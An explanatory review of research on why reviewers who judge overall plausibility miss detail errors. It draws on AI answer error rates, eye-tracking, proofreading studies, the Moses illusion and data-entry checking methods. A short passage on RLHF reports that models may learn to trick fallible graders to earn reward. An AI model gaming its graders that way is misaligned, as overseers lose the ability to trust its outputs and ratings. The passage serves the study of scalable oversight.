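# Whether reviewers who judge overall plausibility miss errors in the details

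## What is gist-level review, and how would one show that it misses details?

Gist-level review is judging whether a piece of work seems right as a whole, without verifying its parts one by one. Editors reading reports, scientists refereeing papers, programmers approving colleagues' code and customers reading chatbots' answers commonly judge work this way and act on that judgment. In item-by-item review, the reviewer instead gives a separate verdict on each claim, number, citation or line and then combines the verdicts. A detail error affects only a small part of a work, such as one figure, one reference or one boundary condition in a program, and leaves the whole plausible. It is an open question whether gist-level review systematically misses such errors.

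Many errors in AI-written answers are in the details. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) sorts 59 expert-confirmed errors in AI answers about heart disease. Of these, 42.4% involve numeric thresholds and 23.7% involve the strength or logic of a recommendation, while only 10.2% are fabricated attributions. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a corpus of Arabic answers with the errors marked, contains 1,789 flawed responses. About 78% of these have a single marked error, and 8.1% of the marked passages are one word long.

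Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, draws a related distinction between verbatim memory (exact words and numbers) and gist memory (essential meaning). According to Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, people store both in parallel, and adults rely on gist whenever the task permits. *Linear Spatial–Numeric Associations Aid Memory for Single Numbers* gives the example of a farmer with 5 sheep, 11 cows and 3 dogs. A reader remembers the exact numbers briefly, but remembers for longer that the farmer has more cows than dogs. If a later sentence gave him 12 cows, it would still fit the gist. The reader would need the verbatim trace to notice the error, and verbatim traces become inaccessible sooner, as *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* notes. The theory makes it plausible that reviewers miss details, but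 it does not settle how well they do when they can check the source as they review. Reyna also argues that the most advanced thinking depends on gist, in law and medicine among other fields.

### The forty-item brief

Suppose an AI model writes a one-page brief for a manager. The brief has 40 checkable items: 20 figures and dates, 12 citations and a code snippet of eight lines. Each item is right with probability 0.98, and errors are independent, so a mistake in one item makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all 40 items are right is 0.98^40, or about 0.446. The chance of at least one error is therefore

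1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.554.

About 55% of such briefs contain an error, although each reads as 98% accurate. Of all briefs, 36% have exactly one error, 14% have two, and 5% have three or more. A brief with one error is still right in 39 places out of 40, so a reader could reasonably call it accurate. For 95% of briefs to be error-free, each item would have to be right about 99.87% of the time, which is one error in roughly 780 items.

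Real systems come fairly close to this arithmetic. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analysed eight systems that look up legal passages before answering a question. On 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, the system with the fewest bad claims averaged 17.9 claims per answer. The reference answers did not support 1.5% of its claims, and 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim, compared with the roughly 24% that the formula above predicts for 17.9 claims at 98.5%. The share of answers falls to 10.7% if one counts only claims that the reference contradicts.

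The estimate's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. Of that system's 30 flawed answers, 15 had one unsupported claim and 15 had several. If errors were independent, roughly eight in ten would have had just one. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) also reports that errors clustered within responses, in a small test of 40. Clustering concentrates errors in fewer briefs, so 55% is probably somewhat too high for a real system with 98% accuracy per item.

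OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* explains that error rates per claim are far lower than error rates per response because most responses contain many claims. Published figures can hide this gap. OpenAI's chart for an earlier model, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives 4.5% of claims as incorrect and 4.8% of responses as flawed, but the response figure covers only major errors, while the claim figure includes minor ones. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one error, major or minor, given the seven or eight claims per response that the chart implies.

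### Human judgement in the training and checking of AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Typically, people compare or score outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the first model to do well on those predictions. An error that raters overlook does not lower the output's score. The concern also applies to reinforcement learning in general. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that models may learn to trick fallible graders, because a successful trick earns a high reward.

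Scalable oversight methods are meant to help people correctly judge AI work that is too long or too hard to check unaided. One such method uses a critic model, an AI that points out possible errors to a human reviewer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) stresses how hard it is to help judges who can see the output of an AI they know is usually right. The forty-item brief is this kind of output.

### Measuring what a reviewer catches

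The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer reports. A false alarm is a reported error that is not an error, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer flags. Take 50 of the forty-item briefs, which makes 2,000 items, of which 40 are wrong and 1,960 are right. Three imaginary reviewers each find 28 of the 40 errors:

| Reviewer | Errors flagged (of 40) | Correct items flagged (of 1,960) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are real errors |
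|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 28 | 20 | 70% | 1% | 58% |
| Suspicious | 28 | 588 | 70% | 30% | 5% |
| Flags 70% of items at random | 28 | 1,372 | 70% | 70% | 2% |

If a study reported only the detection rate, the three reviewers would appear equally good, though the random one has no ability to detect errors. Psychologists often combine the detection rate and the false-alarm rate into one measure of sensitivity, d′, by converting each to a standard normal score and subtracting the false-alarm score from the detection score. Its value is about 2.8 for the careful reviewer, 1.0 for the suspicious one and zero for the random one.

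False alarms can be numerous in practice. In the cardiology study, checking produced 606 flags. The audit confirmed 284 as true errors of the AI and put 235 down to mistakes by the verifier. (The rest were mostly disagreements between sources, along with some mismatched guideline versions.)

False alarms also help to interpret a fall in detection. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on why people who find one abnormality in a medical image tend to miss another. In some radiology studies, the detection rate fell while false alarms stayed level, which suggests a real loss of sensitivity. In others, both fell because readers had become more reluctant to report anything. A reviewer of text could likewise report fewer errors because they needed stronger evidence before reporting one.

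Wrongful approval means accepting an output that is wrong. Some papers call this a false positive, which is easily confused with a false alarm. Wrongful approvals are counted per brief, not per error, so their rate can differ a good deal from the rate of missed errors. A reviewer who catches each error with probability 70%, and rejects a brief only after finding a real error, would still approve about 22% of the flawed briefs. Reviewers will also sometimes reject a flawed brief because of a false alarm, without finding the actual flaw. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per item, the careful reviewer in the table would raise at least one mistaken objection to about a third of the briefs that contain no error.

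### Other reasons for a miss

Suppose a brief gives an infection rate of 3.1% where its source gives 1.3%, and a reviewer approves it. The gist explanation is that she read the sentence, found that it made sense in context, and did not check the number although she could have. Several other explanations could also account for her approval, and each needs its own test.

- She never examined the item. Eye tracking can reveal this, as can a log of which passages and sources she opened.
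- She lacked the knowledge to recognise the error. Experimenters can show her the item by itself afterwards and ask whether it is right, or compare experts with novices.
- She lacked the time. Experimenters can vary the time limit and record how much of it she uses.
- She had no source to compare with. For many figures no amount of care will help without one, so a study should give the source to some reviewers and withhold it from others.
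- She stopped once her verdict was clear. A record of when she stopped, together with versions of the brief that do or do not contain an obvious error, would test this.

Radiology has gone furthest in separating these causes, and its methods are worth borrowing for text. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for nodules. They classed a miss as a search error if the eyes never landed on the nodule, a recognition error if they rested there for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if they stayed longer. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. So in most cases the radiologist had looked at the nodule and still missed it. These proportions vary between studies. *Eye Movements in Medical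 Image Perception* cites one chest X-ray study with very few search errors, and a laboratory task with letters in which search errors were the largest group. Adamo and colleagues add that a single time limit is a crude way to separate recognition errors from decision errors, since different abnormalities take different times to recognise. The difficulty is greater with text, because a reader can look at a number for a full second and understand it without checking it against anything.

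Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, tested early stopping more cleanly. They hid faint faces in photographs of forests and asked 60 people to find every face. Each scene had three versions, with an easy face, a hard face, or both. The hard face was the same, and in the same place, whether or not the easy one was present. People found it 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% of the time when the easy face was also there. People who missed the hard face had searched for an average of 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy one, and 16.5 seconds if the hard face was alone. Wrong clicks were rare in both conditions. Participants spent under 19 seconds per scene on average, with a limit of 30, so a shortage of time is an unlikely explanation. Among 18 radiologists, the detection rate for the hard face also fell when the easy face was present, from 68.5%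 to 50.0%.

Earlier evidence on early stopping was mixed. Adamo and colleagues describe an early study in which radiologists spent as long on films with two abnormalities as on films with one, but still missed more. Early stopping is probably one cause among several. A reviewer who finds one wrong figure, rejects the brief and stops will have a poor detection rate but will not have wrongly approved anything. It is more worrying when a reviewer stops because the brief already seems good, and the experiment with faces did not test that.

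### What each study design can show

To calculate a detection rate, researchers must know which errors a text contains. One way is to plant the errors themselves. If the original text was sound, they can then count reliably how many errors reviewers miss. The count alone doesn't show why reviewers miss them, since all the explanations above predict misses. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. *Beyond Imitation (2026)*, a benchmark of AI peer review, had human raters look at 50 contradictions that an AI model had written into scientific papers. The raters judged that 34% did not follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences. Such incoherent errors are probably easier to notice than natural ones, in which case the detection rate overstates how well reviewers catch natural errors.

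Natural errors avoid that problem, but someone has to decide what counts as an error, and the answer key may be wrong. When OpenAI had people check the claims that its automated grader had assessed for GPT-5, the people and the grader agreed on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to identify more of the real errors than the people did.

Neither kind of error shows that the level of judgement is the cause. To show this, researchers need to have the same work judged in two ways. With the forty-item brief, they would randomly assign reviewers to two groups and give both the same briefs, sources and time. One group would judge whether each brief as a whole is correct. The other would judge each of the 40 items separately, and the researchers would count a brief as incorrect if any item failed. The first group would also mark any errors it noticed,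 so that the researchers could compare detection rates as well as approvals.

The study has to ask both groups whether any item in the brief is wrong. If it instead asks the first group to rate how good the brief is, reviewers may reasonably give a high rating to a brief with one wrong figure, and that rating would not show that they had missed the error.

The groups also need equal time, because item-by-item review usually takes longer. If its advantage disappears when the group giving an overall verdict has as much time, the advantage came from the extra time. A list of 40 items also shows reviewers where to look, so it would be useful to have a third group that receives the list but gives only an overall verdict. If that group does as well as the one giving 40 verdicts, the benefit came from the list. If reviewers giving separate verdicts catch more errors but also raise many more false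 alarms, they may only have become more willing to object. The case against gist-level review is strongest when reviewers with the same time, sources and list find more errors by judging each item, without raising more false alarms, and when those who gave an overall verdict can recognise the errors they missed as soon as someone asks about those items directly.

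## Why do readers overlook errors in text they understand?

Readers often miss doubled words and misspellings, the simplest kind of error, even though catching them takes no source document or specialist knowledge. Huang and Staub (2021) open *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions* with the first paragraph of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, in which they have doubled a "the", left out a "to" and swapped two words. They expect many skilled readers to miss at least one of these errors.

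Huang and Staub conclude from half a century of eye tracking that Kenneth Goodman was mostly wrong about how people read. In 1967 Goodman described reading as a guessing game, in which the skilled reader samples a few cues from the page and fills in the rest. His account would have explained why an author can reread her own paper and miss the same misprint every time.

### What happens during reading

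Skilled readers look directly at most of the words on a page, for about a quarter of a second each. E-Z Reader, a computer model of eye movements, divides the reading of each word into four stages. First, the visual system picks up the rough shapes of several upcoming words, which helps the eyes aim. Second, the reader begins to recognise one word, and the eyes prepare to move on as soon as it seems familiar. Third, the reader finishes identifying the word. Fourth, the reader fits it into the grammar and meaning of the sentence so far, usually while recognising the next word. If the word doesn't fit, the eyes tend to jump back.

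Expectations play a limited part in why readers overlook errors. Readers often skip a word they can predict, but only when they can see in their peripheral vision that the word is there. They also tend to slow down almost immediately at a word that breaks the grammar or makes no sense. Such thorough checking should catch a doubled "the", so it is puzzling that readers miss it.

In a 2019 experiment that Huang and Staub describe, students read sentences such as "Amanda jumped off the the swing and landed on her feet" and said after each test sentence whether anything was wrong with it. They noticed a repeated noun ("swing swing") about 90% of the time, a missing "the" 67% of the time and a repeated "the" only 46% of the time. They hardly ever objected to a correct sentence. In later experiments of similar design, readers noticed about 86% of swaps between neighbouring words.

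Skipping words explains some of the misses, but even when readers looked directly at both copies of "the", they noticed the repetition only 66% of the time. Inattention also explains little. One earlier study found signs of mind-wandering just before readers missed an error, but its errors were glaring, with words swapped from distant parts of the sentence. Slower readers were slightly better at catching repeated "the"s and swapped words, but individual readers did not speed up on the sentences whose errors they missed. Slow reading is also not enough by itself. In a small study, 17 children aged seven and eight read slowly and often looked at both copies of "the", but they reported the repetition only 18% of the time, about as often as they objected to correct sentences.

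### The noisy-channel account

Gibson and colleagues (2013) proposed that readers treat text as a message that may have been damaged on the way. Writers drop words and readers' eyes slip, so the reader infers what the writer probably meant from what seems to be on the page. Huang and Staub set out the inference as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(perceived | intended)

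The left side is the probability that the writer meant a particular sentence, given the one the reader perceived. It is proportional to how likely the writer was to mean that sentence in the first place, multiplied by how likely that sentence was to end up looking like the perceived one.

One of Gibson's test sentences was "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Suppose that only two messages are possible. In the plausible one the daughter receives the candle, and a "to" has gone missing. In the literal one the candle receives the daughter. The following probabilities are invented. The plausible message has a prior probability of 0.999 and the literal one 0.001. A "to" goes missing once in 100 sentences, and a sentence arrives intact with probability 0.99. Then:

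- plausible message: 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999
- literal message: 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099

The plausible message is about ten times as likely, so its probability is 91%. The reader concludes that the daughter got the candle and may never notice that a word was missing.

Readers are more likely to take "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" literally, because the plausible reading requires them to assume that someone added a "to" by accident, which is much rarer than leaving one out. If such an addition happens once in 10,000 sentences, the plausible reading has only a 9% probability, so the reader accepts the literal one. Gibson's participants behaved roughly this way, often supplying a missing "to" but seldom ignoring an extra one.

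Participants also made fewer corrections when the experiment contained many other implausible sentences. In the example, raising the prior probability of the literal message from 0.001 to 0.05 lowers the posterior probability of the plausible message from 91% to 16%. Reviewers are therefore more likely to read a passage charitably when the several pages before it have made good sense.

It is unclear how much of this happens without the reader's knowledge. Gibson's team asked questions such as whether the daughter had received something. A participant who said yes may have noticed the missing word and given the sensible answer anyway. Huang and Staub raise this problem, but they also cite evidence of the same kind of inference during ordinary reading, where no question prompted it.

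The account also needs an extra assumption to explain why the students caught a doubled "the" less often than a missing one. If readers find accidental insertions less believable than accidental omissions, they should do the opposite. The suggested explanation is that readers mistake the second "the" for the same word seen twice, because people often recognise "the" in their peripheral vision just before their eyes land on it. This seldom happens with a longer noun.

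### Do readers take in several words at once?

Mirault and colleagues (2018) explained swapped words differently. They asked people to judge quickly whether five-word French sentences were grammatical. Some were correct sentences with two words swapped, such as "The white was cat big". Participants wrongly accepted 12–16% of these. They made errors on only about 3% of the correct sentences, and on about 3% of sentences such as "The white was cat slowly", which would still be ungrammatical if "was" and "cat" were swapped back. Mirault's team concluded that readers process several words in parallel. On this view, a reader sometimes recognises "cat" before "was" and then uses knowledge of grammar to put the two in the expected order.

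The result looks solid, since Huang and Staub found a miss rate of about 14% in their own experiments, but they doubt that parallel reading explains it. If people read words in parallel, a rare word should lengthen the time spent on the word before it, and most well-controlled experiments have found no such effect. When other researchers flashed two words on a screen together, people could identify either word but not both. Huang and Staub also showed sentences one word at a time, which fixes the order in which readers take in the words. In preliminary data, participants still missed about 20% of the swaps. Parallel reading also doesn't obviously explain why people miss a doubled "the" but catch a doubled noun, or why they miss absent words at all. The noisy-channel account covers all these cases and is the better explanation on present evidence.

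If readers perceive an error and then correct it, one would expect them to hesitate briefly. But although their eyes lingered when they noticed a repeated "the" or two swapped words, their eye movements when they missed the error were statistically indistinguishable from those on a correct sentence. (A missing "the" may be an exception, since readers spent longer on the next noun whether or not they noticed the omission, although a flaw in the materials could explain this.) Huang and Staub suggest that readers make the correction as part of normally fitting a word into the sentence, too quickly to delay their eyes. They also suspect that readers sometimes hold two words in mind before placing either, and then choose the order that makes sense. Nobody has yet built this into a working model and tested it.

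Many of the radiologists who missed a nodule had looked at it for a long time, so an eye tracker could detect something unusual. But readers who miss a small error in a sentence mostly read on without hesitating. A reviewer's feeling of having read smoothly and carefully is therefore weak evidence that the text is free of errors.

### Predictable words and the effect of looking for errors

The noisy-channel account implies that errors should be harder to spot where readers can predict the word. Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, tested this with a 14-page biography of Al Gore adapted from Wikipedia. They misspelled 40 words by changing one vowel in each, repeated ten words and removed ten others. Each misspelled word appeared in a predictable context for some readers and an unpredictable one for others. "Systim",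 for example, followed either "solar" or "cosmos". A context counted as predictable if at least five out of ten people could fill in the word when it was left out of the sentence.

In one experiment, 71 students who read for both errors and meaning detected about 86% of errors in unpredictable words and 80% in predictable ones. Most of the gap came from misspellings in unstressed syllables, where they detected 86% and 77%, respectively. The effect was modest and recurred in two further experiments, though in the last it was reliable across readers but not across individual words. This pattern indicates that readers examine the most expected words least closely.

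The three experiments used the same text with different instructions:

| Instructions | Misspellings found | Repeated words found | Missing words found | False alarms per reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find errors and understand the text | 83% | 48% | 52% | 2.7 |
| Find as many errors as possible | 84% | 54% | 57% | 2.3 |
| Understand the text, and circle any errors noticed | 71% | 31% | 34% | 1.7 |

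People who had to understand the text as well as check it found almost exactly as many misspellings as people who only had to check it. People found fewer when they were not told to look for them. This is mildly encouraging for reviewers because it suggests that they can read for meaning and still catch small errors, at least misspellings.

The size of the drop is uncertain. Harris and Perfetti left out 14 of the 63 people in the third group because they had marked nothing. Counting them as having found no errors would lower the detection rate for misspellings to about 55%, but some of them may have seen errors and not bothered to circle them. The students who did mark errors may also have been less willing to report what they saw, as their lower number of false alarms suggests. These were separate experiments, so other differences between the groups could also have contributed.

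The students in the second row of the table had been told that finding errors was their priority, and they had effectively no deadline. They still overlooked 46% of the repeated words and 43% of the missing words.

In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) studied how people change the way they read when they proofread. Participants first read sentences for comprehension, then checked others for spelling errors. In one experiment the errors were non-words, such as "trcak" for "track", and in the other they were real but wrong words, such as "trial" for "trail".

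| | Non-words | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 89% | 81% |
| Correct sentences wrongly flagged | 2% | 3–4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.05 | 2.53 |
| Speed when reading for meaning (words per minute) | 327 | 304 |
| Speed when proofreading (words per minute) | 299 | 226 |

Readers slowed by about 9% when checking for non-words and by about 26% when checking for wrong words, yet they still caught fewer of the wrong words. The conditions favoured catching errors, since a third of the proofreading sentences contained one and participants saw a three-second "INCORRECT!" message after each wrong answer.

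People looking for non-words spent more time than usual on rare words but not on common ones, and the predictability of a word affected them no more than in ordinary reading. People looking for wrong words slowed down on both rare and common words. They also spent extra time on words that were unexpected in context, mainly when they went back to reread. Schotter and colleagues conclude that readers adjust how they process words to suit the kind of error they expect. If so, a reviewer checking a report for typing mistakes does not also check its sense more closely than usual. The experiments did not test this directly, because each group looked for only one kind of error.

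### The Moses illusion

Readers overlook errors of fact as well as errors of form. In 1981 Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah who had the Ark. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, tabulates two decades of research on this illusion. Across the four questions of this type in Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, people overlooked the wrong name 52% of the time. When the same material appeared as statements to judge true or false, they overlooked it 27% of the time. The experimenters checked that participants knew the relevant facts.

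Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, review the explanations that Reder and Kusbit tested in 1991 for why people overlook a wrong name in a question even when they know the answer.

- People notice the mistake but politely answer the question that the experimenter must have meant. If so, ignoring the wrong name should take extra effort. In fact people were faster and more accurate when told to ignore such mistakes than when told to report them.
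- People never really read the name. But reading times, recorded word by word, were no shorter when the wrong name slipped past. If anything, they were longer.
- People fail to call up the relevant fact. But studying the correct facts just beforehand made people quicker and better at answering, and did not make them better at noticing the wrong names.

The remaining explanation is partial matching. As people read a question, they compare its terms with what they remember and accept a match that is close enough. Moses is a biblical figure who has much in common with Noah, so readers often overlook his name in a question about the ark, but they notice Nixon's. The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira uses the term "good-enough" comprehension for a similar idea, that readers often build an interpretation only as detailed as their immediate purpose requires.

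Accepting a loose match is usually sensible, because people rarely phrase a question exactly as the listener stored the fact. But it can lead people to miss an error when the wrong term suits the topic. Büttner lists a Dutch study in which people overlooked 29% of wrong terms that were closely related to the correct ones and 16% of those that were more distantly related. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked where the survivors of an air crash should be buried, and only 60% of people noticed the problem. When "surviving dead" replaced "survivors", 23% noticed. In a further experiment, detection ranged from 26% to 46% when the accident was a plane crash, and from 73% to 93% when it was a bicycle crash. Everyone knows that survivors are not buried, but people expect deaths after a plane crash, so a question about burial seems to belong there.

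The most useful figures for judging reviewers come from the second experiment by Kamas and colleagues. One group only had to say whether each question was distorted, while the other also had to answer the undistorted ones. Everyone then took a test of the underlying facts, such as who brought the animals into the Ark, and the researchers counted only the items that a person got right on that test. On those items, according to Büttner, the first group caught 62% of the distortions and the second 40%. So even people who knew the relevant fact and only had to look for distortions missed 38% of them.

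The gap between the two groups is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from a greater readiness to call any question distorted. The same problem affects several attempts to reduce the illusion. In Kamas and colleagues' first experiment, each student studied some correct facts with the key name in capitals ("NOAH"), some with the answer in capitals ("TWO") and some with no capitals. Detection was 75%, 63% and 70% respectively. But students also rejected slightly more of the sound questions after studying the fact with the name in capitals, and their sensitivity did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Similarly, in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, a hard-to-read font helped people notice distorted questions but also led to fewer correct answers to sound ones.

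More specific help improved detection. In another experiment by Kamas's team, which Büttner lists, people detected the error 59% of the time after a preliminary question that drew attention to a difference between the right and wrong terms, compared with 47% after an irrelevant question. In a French-language study, people overlooked the wrong name 9% of the time when the sentence put it in focus ("It was Moses who...") and 34% of the time when the sentence focused on another word. Both results suggest that people can use what they know if something directs them to the right item, although putting a word in focus may also make them more willing to object to it.

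### Does it help to know the text already?

Studies disagree on whether familiarity with a text makes its errors harder to find, as it should if predictability hides errors. Levy and Begin, in *Proofreading familiar text* (1984), found that people detected spelling errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. They attributed this to more efficient processing, and saw no sign that readers had skipped the visual or semantic analysis of the words. Pilotti and Chodorow (2012), however, found that detection fell as familiarity rose. According to Harris and Perfetti, Pilotti and Chodorow suspected that the results differed because Levy's participants proofread whole essays, while their own read whole essays and then proofread only excerpted sentences.

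How people came to know the text also seems to matter. Harris and Perfetti report that, in earlier work by Pilotti's group, typing out a passage helped people notice its misspellings later, but writing their own essay from its information did not. One plausible explanation is that familiarity frees attention for checking but also strengthens expectations about what the page contains. Copying a passage leaves a memory of its exact words, so a changed word may stand out, while composing an essay mainly leaves a memory of what the writer meant to say. That would put authors at a disadvantage when proofreading their own drafts, but these results are too mixed to support a firm rule about authors and fresh readers.

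### From misprints to wrong facts

The noisy-channel account explains misprints better than it explains wrong figures. A brief gives the infection rate as 3.1%, but its source gives 1.3%. Suppose a reader finds the two values equally believable and thinks a writer would mistype one as the other once in 1,000 times. By the formula above, the probability that the writer meant 3.1% is 99.9%. That inference is correct, because the writer did mean 3.1% but was wrong about the infection rate. A reader silently corrects a misprint, but she may perceive a wrong figure accurately and believe it.

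More careful proofreading would not do much to help a reviewer catch a wrong but believable figure. Schotter and colleagues break reading down into recognising that a string of letters is a word, identifying its exact letters, retrieving its meaning, combining it with the other words, and judging whether it fits the sentence. Such a figure passes all of these checks, so the reviewer could find the error only by comparing the figure with something outside the sentence.

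The Moses illusion is a closer parallel when the reviewer knows the right answer. A cardiologist who reads a wrong dose threshold is in much the same position as someone who knows the ark was Noah's, and may miss the error if the number is close enough to the usual one. Huang and Staub cite an eye-tracking study in which errors of meaning, like repeated and swapped words, disrupted reading only when people consciously noticed them.

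The percentages do not carry over to professional reviewers. Most participants were students reading single sentences or trivia questions, and most knew that errors were coming. The errors were also often far more frequent than the 2% of items in the forty-item brief. Professional reviewers may do better because they know their subject and have a stake in the result, or worse because they seldom know that an error is present and much of what they read is right. The type of error may matter too. A repeated "the" is trivial, but a dropped "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, so readers may not miss it as often as they miss a dropped "the".

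## How well do people check numbers?

To catch a wrong but believable figure, a reviewer has to compare it with something else. The simplest case is checking figures typed into a computer against the paper form they came from. The source is at hand, the task takes no expert knowledge, and it is clear what counts as an error. Kimberly Barchard, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, ran a series of experiments on this task with her students and colleagues.

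### Comparing typed figures with the original

In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011), 38 students were given a spreadsheet to check against the 20 paper data sheets behind it, which had 34 entries each, or 680 in total. The researchers had planted errors in the spreadsheet, and the students had to find and correct them by one of three methods. In visual checking, they compared the screen with the paper by eye. In reading aloud, they watched the screen while the experimenter read out the paper sheet. In double entry, they retyped everything, and the computer highlighted each cell where the two versions differed.

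| Method | Students | Average number of wrong entries left, out of 680 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual checking | 12 | 12.42 |
| Reading aloud with a partner | 7 | 1.14 |
| Double entry | 19 | 0.47 |

After visual checking, about 1.8% of entries were still wrong, close to the 2% error rate of the forty-item brief. The poster does not report how many errors the researchers planted, so these figures cannot be converted into detection rates. Only the difference between visual checking and double entry was statistically significant.

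Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, used a larger sample and errors that people made naturally. They had 195 students type in 30 data sheets, using double entry, visual checking or no check. The visual checkers left about 31 times as many errors as the double-entry group (2,958% more) and did not do significantly better than the students who did no check. Two-thirds of the visual checkers' datasets gave a wrong value for coefficient alpha, which measures how consistently a questionnaire's questions agree with one another. Some of these values were off by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

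*Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest experiment, which had 412 students and again used planted errors. It added a fourth method, reading the paper sheet aloud alone while checking the screen. Double entry was again clearly the most accurate. Reading aloud with a partner had looked nearly perfect when seven people tried it, but in this experiment it was often substantially less accurate than reading aloud alone. The 2011 poster had urged researchers to abandon visual checking in favour of double entry or reading aloud, but the 2019 paper recommends visual checking or reading aloud alone when double entry is not possible.

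Ibarra, Willick and colleagues (2016), in *Partner Read Aloud*, timed 154 students and found that double entry took significantly longer than any other method, averaging 46.7 minutes, or about four seconds per entry. Reading with a partner was the fastest, possibly because the experimenter read at a steady pace. That pace may also have hurt accuracy, since a student who hesitates over one entry may not hear the next.

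Double entry takes longer, which could explain all of its advantage. *Full speed ahead* (Angosta, Ebmeyer and colleagues, 2016) found a correlation of 0.14 between the time the same 154 students took and the number of entries they got right, so time accounted for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. This is fairly weak evidence against the time explanation, because many students corrected every error, which left little variation to account for, and the least accurate students had spent very little time. The calculation also pooled all four methods. None of these experiments made visual checkers work for as long as the double-entry group, so some of the advantage may still come from the extra time.

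### Why forced comparison works

A visual checker has to read an entry on paper, remember it, find the matching cell and notice any difference. She can skip any of the 680 entries, and a skipped entry looks the same afterwards as a verified one. People also check in different ways. Smith-Spark, Katz and colleagues (2015) describe an eye-tracking study of people checking labels against a specification sheet. Some compared one piece of information at a time, others memorised several and checked them in a single pass over the label, and a few had no obvious system. These differences appeared among experienced workers as well as students.

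With double entry, the checker has to read each figure on the paper to type it, and the computer compares the two entries. It misses an error only if the second typing repeats it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people mistype one entry in 100 and that one in ten of those mistakes would match an existing error. The comparison would then miss one error in 1,000. A visual checker would have to catch 99.9% of errors to do as well.

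The comparison shows only that two entries differ, so someone still has to decide which is right. In the 2019 experiment, Barchard and colleagues found that whenever students using double entry left an error, they had made the two versions match, sometimes by adding a new error. The students had apparently tried to make the versions agree without going back to the paper records. The researchers suggest having a different person resolve the mismatches.

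The advantage of double entry looks smaller in practice. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008. Data typed once had errors in 0.29% of fields, about twice the 0.14% for data typed twice. However, these figures come from different studies, some of which used automatic checks on single entry, and differences in how researchers count errors can alone change a rate by a factor of two or more. The laboratory experiments are therefore better evidence for comparing the methods, though the pooled rates are a better guide to how much double entry could reduce errors in practice.

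Many more errors occur before anyone types, when someone picks out the values a study needs from a patient's medical record. On average, 6.57% of those fields are wrong, about 23 times the rate for typing once. If that person writes the wrong blood pressure on the form, typing the form twice won't catch the error. The meta-analysis also had some trouble extracting numbers consistently. At least a year after first extracting the data, the same reviewer repeated the work for a tenth of the papers. Agreement between the two readings was 97% for the number of fields inspected but only 85% for the number of errors.

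### Conflicts that a reader could find on the page

Many reviewers have only the finished text. Some wrong numbers are obvious on their own, such as an infection rate of 310%, and software can catch many of these by rejecting values outside an allowed range. An infection rate of 3.1% looks plausible, but it conflicts with a count of 13 infections among 1,000 patients elsewhere on the page. If the page has no related figure, a reviewer needs the source to show that the rate is wrong.

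Cole, Nowbar and colleagues (2015), in *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, studied numbers that conflict with others on the page. Three scientists independently read 100 published reports of clinical trials, 50 of which journals had later retracted, without knowing which. They looked for statements that contradicted each other mathematically or logically, and did not use any specialist knowledge of the field. A fourth, senior scientist then joined them to go through all the candidates, and a discrepancy counted only if all four agreed on it. Some of their examples take no more than school arithmetic:

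| What the report stated | Why it cannot be right |
|---|---|
| 23 of 57 patients (42%) took a certain drug | 23 out of 57 is 40% |
| 31.2% of 200 patients had a certain kind of heart attack | Each patient is 0.5% of the group, so the figure must be a multiple of 0.5% |
| The median stay in intensive care was 13 days, with a range of 14 to 444 | A median cannot lie outside the range |
| Subgroups of 5, 5 and 6 patients, 15 in total | The subgroups add up to 16 |
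| An average blood measurement of 1.04 in the abstract and 1.16 in the results | Both figures describe the same group at the same time |

The three readers and the senior scientist found 479 discrepancies in total. Of these, 299 (62%) were noticed by only one reader, 78 (16%) by two, and 69 (14%) by all three. Only the senior scientist noticed the other 33. Counting each reader's finds separately gives 662, or about 221 per reader, so the average reader caught 46% of the known discrepancies. The true detection rate is probably lower, because all four people are likely to have missed some discrepancies. One reader may also have caught many more than the other two.

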